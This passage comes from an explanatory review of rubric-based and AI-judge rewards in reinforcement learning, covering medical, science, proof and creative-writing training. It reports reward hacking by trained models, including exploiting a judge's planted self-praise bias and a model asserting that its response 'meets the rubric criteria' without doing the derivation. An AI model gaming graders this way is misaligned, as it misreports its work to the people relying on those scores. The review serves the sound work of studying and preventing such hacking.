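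Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where w is the criterion's weight and the sums run over all criteria and test prompts. If the judge newly accepts 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

| Training judge | Domain | Agreement with panel | Wrongly accepted, before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
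| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of this is noise. A borderline criterion also counts as newly accepted if the judge's verdict on it happens to change, so even a policy that wasn't exploiting anything would have a rate above zero. The increase under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of reward hacking than the rate itself. The increase was also about 25 points in medicine for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy didn't help.

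With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy trained with that judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

GPT-5.4 described why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types.

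- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The judge accepts a response that meets only part of a criterion, like the chest-pain response that says what to do but not why.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something that the response never says. For example, it might assume that "get help quickly" means calling an ambulance.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim.

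The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Better judges therefore seem to make the same kinds of errors, but fewer of them. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would be a sensible way to address the first type.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly that a judge's bias can cause hacking. The researchers added a known bias to the reward, such as a 0.5 bonus for responses containing self-praise, and tracked the score without the bonus. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

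Policies found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because training reinforced both together. Training on HealthBench without an added bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

### When the rubric omits what matters

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad response. The chest-pain rubric has no criterion against recommending a dangerous drug. A response that meets all three criteria but also recommends such a drug would score 1.0, even with a better judge.

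To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

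They think the imbalance in the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims. This evidence is correlational, and they didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

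The preference for the original model also comes from AI judges, but they usually favour longer responses, so a preference for its shorter ones is harder to dismiss as bias. Using the stronger judge in training reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

A developer can find judging errors by giving the same rubric to a better judge, but finding omissions in the rubric requires someone to assess the responses without relying on it.

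### How a weighted sum hides a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a clinical study, found a similar reversal but attributes it to how the points are added up. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is how well responses meet HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is how well they meet a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

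Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

In a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can make up for missing the most important one. A chest-pain response that only says to call an ambulance scores 0.5, the same as one that meets the other two criteria but never mentions an ambulance.

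The researchers could see this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

The alternative, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups, and a response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. For example, suppose mentioning the ambulance and giving good advice on waiting form one group worth 8 points. Good advice on waiting then adds 0.8 to the reward if the response also mentions the ambulance, and nothing if it doesn't. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its points if the response makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

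| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the points are combined helped, while shortening the responses hardly helped. But a single overall score, the implicit method from *Rubrics as Rewards*, is simpler and worked about as well as ProRubric in medicine, though ProRubric's advantage was clearer in science. None of these rewards brought appropriateness close to the untrained model's level.

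Fine-tuning on ready-made responses from the same dataset did much better, with an appropriateness score of 66.3 and a HealthBench score similar to ProRubric's. But it lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by about 5 points, and it requires someone to supply the responses. If the only aim were better medical advice, this experiment suggests that fine-tuning would be a better choice than any of the rubric rewards.

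Missing prohibitions and the practice of adding up scores for separate criteria probably both contribute to the problem. Removing the failure clauses, which supply some of the missing prohibitions, lowered ProRubric's appropriateness by 2.3 points. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28 points lost.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with judges that have no rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model to the one trained with a weighted sum. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in only 1.2%, so a developer's conclusion could depend on which judge they used.

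Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum of rubric scores with a statistical model like those used to score exams. The model estimates a response's quality from the pattern of criteria it meets, and gives more weight to criteria that distinguish well between the current rollouts. Across four sets of rubrics, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO.

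### Making the reward harder to exploit

Other remedies keep the weighted sum and change the rubric or the training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each step, so a trick aimed at one criterion doesn't always raise the reward. All rollouts for a prompt use the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable.

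They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and regularly checked it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The table shows the scores from the stronger judge on new benchmarks.

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Best score in the run | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
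| Science | About half | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the later decline but barely changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would give a better model than training with dropout for 600 steps.

Dropout also works less well when a rubric has overlapping criteria. If three criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, and this improved the stronger judge's scores further.

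To find a good stopping point without paying for a stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues use the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and calculate

Δ = average of [ℓ(y|x) − ℓ(y|x, C)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. For example, if a response averages −0.9 with the rubric in the prompt and −1.2 without it, the difference is −0.3. As the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, Δ moves towards zero.

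In all four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward kept rising until the end or nearly the end, so under the weak judge it didn't show that the panel's score was declining. But Δ can't reveal what the rubric omits, because it only measures how closely the policy follows the rubric. With the strong judge, Δ kept improving through the end of the medical run, even though the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

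*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to repair omissions in a rubric before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as correctly naming Paris as the capital of France but placing it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

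On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics gave the better response a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests. The repairs cover only defects that the attacking model finds, and a policy in training may find others because it makes far more attempts.

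How well reinforcement learning with a rubric reward works also depends on the model's starting point. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the student model first writes responses without the rubric, and training moves its next-token probabilities at each position towards those of a stronger teacher that is given the rubric. Reinforcement learning with the rubric reward follows. On HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.673 with this method, 0.607 when fine-tuning on the teacher's responses replaced the first stage, and 0.583 with reinforcement learning alone.

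The method also produced much less reward hacking than fine-tuning first. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, a model that had started with fine-tuning wrote that a full derivation was provided and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it a perfect score, but gave only 0.648 to the distilled model, which actually worked on the derivation.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 1.7% of the distilled model's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, this time telling it to give no credit for claims alone. The fine-tuned model's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the distilled model's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Including that instruction during training might have prevented much of the hacking, but someone would have had to notice the hacking first.

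A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit or a required number, without a judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that using programs where possible and showing the judge only what it needed reduced exploitable errors.

### Judges of written proofs

Developers can more easily test whether a judge is right when it grades mathematical proofs, because a proof is either valid or not, and a mathematician can usually find out which. This is true even of proofs written in ordinary language, which, unlike proofs in Lean, have no program to check them.

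Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge this way. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. If the mathematicians' grade is s and the judge's is s′, the judge earns

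1 − |s′ − s|.

The judge could earn full reward by giving the right grade for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors the judge reported were real and justified the grade, and multiplied the judge's reward by the result. This raised the second model's average rating of the judge's explanations from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the judge's grades less accurate.

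The judge then provides the reward for a model that writes proofs. That model also has to grade its own work, and apart from a formatting check, its reward is

0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment).

If the policy writes a worthless proof and correctly explains why it is worthless, it gets a reward of 0.24, but if it claims the proof is perfect, it gets 0. A valid proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. This scheme rewards the policy for finding and fixing its own mistakes before it finishes.

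As the policy improves, its errors become harder to find, so the judge needs new training data. Shao and colleagues had the judge examine each new proof many times, then ran further checks on any errors it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest grade held up, the proof received that grade. If no reported error held up, it received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to a mathematician. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading, and its grades agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

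For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the top proof for each problem. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

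These expert grades are stronger evidence than the comparisons with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which DeepSeek's own judge graded answers to easier problems. They show that an AI judge can provide a useful reward for difficult work when people have trained it on reliable grades and can check its results.

The rubric is also unusually complete, because people mostly want a competition proof to be valid. Medical advice is only partly like this. An expert can show that a judge accepted a wrong dose, but it is harder to settle how much detail to give a worried parent.

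## What happens when models are trained on creative writing?

Only readers can judge a story, unlike a proof, and readers disagree. So before we ask whether training improves a model's stories, we need to know how well anyone can tell a better story from a worse one.

### How often readers agree

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, had three professional annotators with some background in creative writing compare 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from a trained model and one from the same model before training. All three annotators preferred the same story in 70.8% of the pairs, and any two of them agreed 77% to 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.548, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. An earlier study of creative writing found about 0.6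 among expert readers.

Experts may agree more than the general public does. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) cites a 1982 psychology study in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. It also points out that creative writing degrees assign very similar reading lists. But studying the same books could easily give people similar tastes, so this agreement doesn't prove that experts see a quality other readers miss.

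### The taste ceiling

Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on half of all story pairs and 90 to 10 on the other half. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a randomly chosen reader on 60% of the close pairs and 90% of the clear ones. That is 75% overall, and no single ranking of the stories can do better.

Two readers would agree with each other even less often, on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the close pairs and 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the clear ones, or 67% overall. A judge with 75% accuracy would therefore match a reader's choice more often than another reader would.

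The ceiling also depends on how a benchmark collects its labels. If three readers vote on each pair, their majority matches the majority of all readers on 64.8% of close pairs and 97.2% of clear ones. A judge that always picks the text most readers prefer would then score 81%. With hundreds of votes per pair, the same judge would score nearly 100%, although it would still disagree with a quarter of individual choices.

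If readers split 60–40 between two stories, they may have settled tastes, with 60% always preferring story A and the rest always preferring story B. Or every reader may be unsure and pick A six times in ten. Asking the same people again would show which is true, since settled readers would always repeat their choice and unsure ones would repeat it only 52% of the time.

When 60% of readers prefer one of two passages, the split may arise because individual readers are unsure which is better. In that case the disagreement is noise, and collecting more votes averages it out. But if readers have settled tastes that differ, a model given each reader's identity could predict every choice correctly, and averaging the votes discards the information it would need. Training on the average then teaches the model to write for the majority.

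Motwani and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 80% of the time on average. If they are typical readers, the highest possible rate of agreement with an individual reader on those stories is between 80% and 89%. It would be 80% if readers agreed completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, and 89% if they split by the same amount on every comparison.

### Testing judges against readers

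LitBench tests whether a judge can predict which of two stories got more votes on a Reddit forum where members write stories from shared prompts. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also removed pairs with similar vote counts and balanced the rest so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 for training.

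| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 58.1 |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73.1 |
| Trained judge that reasons before choosing | 72 |
| Trained judge that only names its choice | 78 |
| Trained reward model that scores each story | 78 |

Training a fairly small model on these votes worked better than prompting a much larger one to judge the writing. But the small model learned the preferences of this particular forum. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found the winners often had an unexpected twist or a good joke. A policy trained on this reward would presumably learn to write more twists and jokes.

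They also tested their best reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 10 to 13 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Readers chose the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored story 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

This is a large drop from 78%, and model-written stories are the ones a reward model has to rank during training. The drop may be partly because a model's best and worst stories are so similar that readers had little reason to prefer one over another.

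Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the easy clues altogether in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by language models, in genres from poetry to advertising. They filtered out texts with serious errors, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. On average, fourteen untrained AI judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time, and four conventional reward models did so 52.7% of the time.

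Ying and colleagues contrast these scores with 81.8% for reward models that reason before they choose, but that is the English score of one such model. The three they tested average about 65% over both languages. The conventional models may also look worse than they should, because one of the four was built to score mathematics. Two of the four have almost identical English scores in every genre, which could be a mistake in the table.

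It isn't clear that reasoning helps models judge stories. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of the trained judges on LitBench. On WritingPreferenceBench, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning reward model from the same series as the top-scoring model scored only 62.5% in English.

Newer judges are not much more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on a sample of 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, showing each pair in both orders. Average accuracy across runs with and without a rubric was 57.8%.

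If a judge changes its choice when the two texts swap places, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on that pair is 50%. The last column below uses this to calculate accuracy on the pairs where the judge's choice stayed the same.

| Judge, without a rubric | Accuracy (%) | Pairs where swapping changed the choice (%) | Accuracy on the other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
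| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash looks mediocre overall, but it is right on 72% of the pairs where it gives the same answer both times. This figure is rough because it covers only about 100 pairs. A developer could use such a judge by asking it about each pair twice and ignoring the pairs where its answer changes. Consistency alone is a poor reason to choose a judge, since Kimi-K2.6 is the most consistent of the five but its accuracy is barely above chance.

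Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2%, while the other judges' accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. But a reference answer, which stories don't have, raised the same judges' average accuracy from 55% to 82% when Chen and colleagues had them check whether long reasoning reached the correct answer.

Researchers are still working on better judges for stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticises existing reward models for scoring or choosing stories without explaining why one is better, and *StoryAlign* (2026) develops and tests reward models specifically for stories. *EnGRICH* (October 2026) uses critiques written by people to improve judges, and still includes LitBench's 2,480 pairs in its tests.

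### What a weak judge can teach

A judge that is right 57% of the time may still be useful for training, because training averages over many thousands of comparisons. Motwani and colleagues work out when it helps. Let Δ be the difference in quality between two of the model's stories, and q the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the judge chooses one of the two, the expected gain over taking a story at random is

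gap = E[|Δ| (q − ½)].

Suppose one lighthouse story has a quality of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the judge picks the better one 60% of the time. The chosen story has an average quality of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.50 for a random choice. The gain of 0.02 is the quality gap between the stories (0.2) times the judge's accuracy above chance (0.1).

This is a version of the generation-verification gap for two samples. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised reinforcement learning step, using the judge's win rates as the reward, raises average quality by about

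(β/2) × gap,

where β sets the size of the step. So even a slightly skilled judge can improve the policy, provided its errors don't favour the worse stories.

The gap can disappear during training. If all the model's stories become equally good or equally bad, Δ is zero and even a perfect judge provides no training signal. If the stories become too good for the judge to tell apart, q falls to one half. If the policy learns a trick that the judge rewards but readers don't like, q falls below one half on the pairs where the trick decides the judgment, and each training step makes the writing worse.

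The proof treats quality as a single number. When readers have settled but different tastes, that number can only be some average of their opinions.

### Judges of pairs, and stories with rules

*Writing-Zero* (2025) first trains a judge that sets out its own principles and writes a critique before picking the better of two texts. It then trains the writing model on the judge's choices, using bootstrapped relative policy optimization. The paper presents this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), although the judge's choices still reflect learned preferences.

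Part of a creative request, such as a word limit, may be easy to check. If someone asks for a lighthouse story of under 500 words, the best-written draft might run to 900. *RLMR* (2025) combines a reward for writing quality with a check on such constraints.

Suppose four drafts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 for their writing, and the 0.9 draft is too long. A fixed penalty of 0.2 lowers its reward to 0.7 and the average to 0.6, so training would still make the overlong draft more likely. The penalty must exceed a third of a point to bring the draft below average in this group, and the required penalty would differ in another group. RLMR therefore adjusts the reward so that drafts that break a constraint always get a negative advantage.

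With this method, Qwen2.5-32B reached 86.65% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and a win rate of 11.56% on WriteEval, a writing benchmark. Human readers also preferred its writing. A win rate depends on the opponent, so the 11.56% isn't comparable with the win rates in other experiments.

### Adding criteria one at a time

In Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), the method in Motwani and colleagues' paper, the model judges its own stories using a rubric that grows during training. RcRL doesn't need human preference labels or a stronger model.

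1. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares every pair of stories on one criterion at a time. A story's score on that criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats.
3. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.
4. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by σ updates the policy.
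5. Every 100 steps, another criterion joins the rubric, until there are 13.

If a story beats six of the other seven on the newest criterion and averages three wins on the earlier ones, its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ½ × 3/7 = 0.64.

The rubric starts with whether the story follows the prompt, then adds plot and character. Originality comes last, at step 1,200 of 1,300. By then each prompt takes 28 × 13 = 364 comparisons, so larger groups or longer rubrics would require a lot of compute.

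Comparing stories with each other keeps the policy from raising its reward just by making the judge more generous. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half. Because that average never changes, developers need another way to tell whether the stories are improving.

Judging criteria separately should also make the reward more informative. Motwani and colleagues calculate that a single verdict on K equally weighted criteria carries roughly 1/K² as much information about any one of them as a verdict on that criterion alone, or about 1/169 for 13 criteria. The calculation assumes that the judge can assess one criterion, such as dialogue, without being swayed by another, such as plot, which is doubtful for a small model.

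They chose the interval of 100 steps after training models on one criterion each for 200 steps. Scores on the chosen criterion kept rising, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. A judge's scores for "emotional resonance" can evidently keep rising while the model's stories get worse.

### Can the model recognise its better stories?

Before training, Motwani and colleagues checked whether the gap they rely on exists. A model wrote N stories for a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others from outside the selection. The chosen stories won more than half the time from N = 2 upwards. Their win rate rose with N and was higher for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

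This test uses GPT-5.2's judgments as the correct answers, but GPT-5.2 matched human annotators on only 52.7% of Chen and colleagues' sample. The result shows that Qwen's choices tend to agree with GPT-5.2's, and is weaker evidence of what readers would choose. The human study is therefore the most important evidence in the paper.

### Results

The annotators preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the untrained one in 70.5% of comparisons. They also preferred it on each narrower question, from 61.5% for coherence to 66.5% for creativity. They saw the stories in random order and showed no significant preference for longer ones.

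The automatic tests also included a model trained with a fixed rubric, which the judge used to score each story individually, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. All win rates are against the untrained model.

| Measure | Untrained | Fixed rubric | RcRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FictionBench win rate, GPT-5.2 as judge (%) | – | 57.5 | 73.9 |
| Creative Writing v3 win rate, GPT-5.2 (%) | – | 61.1 | 69.3 |
| Creative Writing v3 win rate, Claude 4.5 Opus (%) | – | 51.7 | 59.2 |
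| Creative Writing v3 win rate, DeepSeek V3.2 (%) | – | 53.9 | 65.4 |
| Creative Writing v3 rubric score, GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 50.1 |
| Creative Writing v3 rubric score, Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 rubric score, DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 58.1 |
| LechMazur score (stories with ten required elements) | 77.0 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

Claude scored the model's stories slightly lower on the rubric after RcRL, even though it preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons. On LechMazur, RcRL scores barely higher than the fixed rubric.

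Each model writes two stories for each of FictionBench's 20 prompts, so a run has 40 pairs. GPT-5.2 judges each pair seven times, which makes its verdicts more consistent but doesn't increase the number of stories. With 40 pairs, a win rate near 74% has a standard error of about 7 points. The lead over the fixed rubric is more reliable than that standard error suggests, because it also appears in an average over five random seeds. Small differences between versions of the method are less reliable.

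| Version | Creative Writing v3 win rate (%) | FictionBench win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Fixed rubric, scores, some criteria dropped at random | 55.4 | 65.7 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Growing rubric, scores | 61.4 | 55.7 |
| Growing rubric, comparisons (RcRL) | 69.3 | 73.9 |
| RcRL without extra weight on the newest criterion | 66.1 | 72.1 |
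| RcRL with criteria in random order, three versions | 51.4–72.1 | 73.9–81.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing stories instead of scoring them. With a fixed rubric, this change raised the FictionBench win rate by 12 points. The growing rubric added another 4 points when the judge compared stories, and nothing when it scored them. The fixed rubric with comparisons also scored 82.0 on LechMazur, higher than RcRL.

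Ordering the criteria carefully doesn't seem to matter either, since random orders did at least as well on FictionBench. But the scores of the three random versions differed by more than 20 points on Creative Writing v3, far more than the difference between RcRL and its closest rival. The growing rubric may help, but these experiments don't show how much.

RcRL worked on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with FictionBench win rates rising from 54.6% to 75.2% as the Qwen models got larger. Nobody has shown whether this continues at the size of leading models. A person also has to write the rubric, and human readers compared the trained model only with its own starting point. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model in 40.0% of comparisons with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, up from 12.1% before training, and in 27.9% of comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter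 one, up from 1.8%, so it still judged the larger models' stories to be better.

### The same method on health questions

Motwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench with 13 general criteria, adding one every 50 steps. The table shows how much the model improved from before training on all questions and on a subset whose criteria several medical professionals had approved.

| Method | All questions (%) | Approved subset (%) |
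|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | +8.26 | +7.53 |
| Separate rubric for each question | +13.52 | +10.52 |
| Growing rubric, scores | +13.40 | +23.87 |
| RcRL | +14.60 | +25.38 |

Here the growing rubric produced most of the gain and comparisons added little, the opposite of the pattern in fiction. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can meaningfully score whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but not whether a plot is clear. This explanation is plausible, and it is useful to a developer who can't run hundreds of comparisons per prompt.

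The first three criteria in this rubric are factual accuracy, avoiding harmful advice and not inventing details. Medical rubrics in earlier experiments put little weight on criteria like these, and judges who didn't see those rubrics often preferred the untrained model. HealthBench scores also come from a rubric, so it would be worth having judges who haven't seen it compare the trained and untrained models here too.

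### Learning from expert writers

Another way to improve the reward is to base it on the judgment of better readers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning with rubrics aligned with human experts to train models to write better text, so that AI research agents can communicate better. Clear technical prose is an easier target than fiction because experts can say fairly exactly what makes it clear. For stories, the method would replace a crowd's taste with that of chosen experts. That may well be an improvement, but developers would still have to decide whose taste to use.

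Fine-tuning on an author's books needs no reward, so nobody has to define good style or recognise it in a draft. The model also learns features that no rubric lists, such as how the author mixes long and short sentences. However, it copies the author's bad habits along with the strengths, and training doesn't push it to write better than the books.

The method can also fail, as it did when Gurung and Lapata's fine-tuned model produced badly repetitive text. But that model was small and was trained on books by various authors, so its failure is weak evidence about a larger model trained on one author's complete works.

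### When every story is the same story

Paired comparisons don't detect whether a model writes the same thing every time. A model that answered every request for a lighthouse story with the same excellent story could win every comparison, but a person who asked twice would notice the repetition.

Training on readers' preferences tends to produce this sameness even when the judge is perfectly fair. Suppose a model writes two kinds of ending, tragic and happy, equally often, and 60% of readers prefer the tragic one. The judge picks a tragic ending over a happy one 60% of the time and chooses at random between two of the same kind. If p is the share of tragic endings, the expected win rates are

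tragic: 0.5p + 0.6(1 − p)
happy: 0.4p + 0.5(1 − p).

The difference is 0.1 whatever p is. In the idealised update that Motwani and colleagues analyse, each step therefore multiplies the odds of a tragic ending by e^(0.1β). With β = 1, the model writes tragic endings 99% of the time after 46 steps, although 40% of readers prefer happy ones. The reward reflects this split, but the policy that maximises it writes only tragic endings.

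Researchers can measure sameness by tracking the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities during training, or by counting repeated phrases in finished stories. With a fixed rubric, Motwani and colleagues' model ended training with 73% of its original entropy, and its score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6. Some of its stories also contained stray symbols or foreign words mid-sentence. With RcRL, the model kept 93% of its original entropy, and the repetition score fell to 7.5. With comparisons but no growing rubric, entropy fell to 83% within 300 steps, so changing the criteria seems to help here.

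Neither measure shows whether the stories themselves differ. A model can phrase the keeper's death in a hundred ways and still kill him in every story. To get closer to content, a program can compare the model's internal representations of its drafts. Motwani and colleagues tried a bonus of this kind,

bonus(i) = hᵢᵀ Σ⁻¹ hᵢ, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ,

where hᵢ is a list of numbers representing draft i and λ is a small constant. Suppose seven of eight drafts have the same representation and the eighth is completely different. With λ close to zero, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1. Training then favours the unusual draft, whether it is inventive or just odd.

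Adding this bonus to RcRL lowered the FictionBench win rate from 73.9% to 60.0%. The other safeguard, a penalty for drifting from the original model, lowered it to 50.5%, so the training achieved almost nothing. Win rates may undervalue variety because they compare only two stories at a time, but a developer who cares only about winning comparisons has little reason to use either safeguard.

The paper's sample stories show that high entropy doesn't guarantee distinctive writing. One prompt asks for a chapter about an envoy who slips away from official functions to explore a distant colony. Both the untrained and trained models open with the envoy's boots, clicking on cobblestones in the untrained model's story and crunching on gravel in the trained model's. Both invent three peoples with names like Talvans and Thalari. Both also include an official who calls something a luxury, understanding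 in one story and listening in the other.

The trained version has more physical detail and a sharper conflict. But it leaves out the cloak that the prompt asks for, even after 1,300 training steps with a criterion for following the prompt. Near the end, the envoy also explains the moral aloud, despite a criterion against doing that. This evidence is anecdotal because it comes from one prompt, but anyone could repeat the exercise by reading ten of a model's stories in a row.

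## Does training on checkable tasks improve performance on the rest?

Training a model to write stories means rewarding it according to someone's taste. Developers wouldn't need that reward if training models on mathematics and code also improved their writing, advice and research.

AI companies are betting that it will, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he describes their expectation that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will pick up general skills, such as how to keep making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. Others expect abilities to grow where checks exist and lag elsewhere. Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which supplies training tasks to AI developers, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalization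 happens but that it has "fundamental limitations". (Scale would presumably sell fewer tasks if skills carried over easily.)

### From mathematics to other subjects

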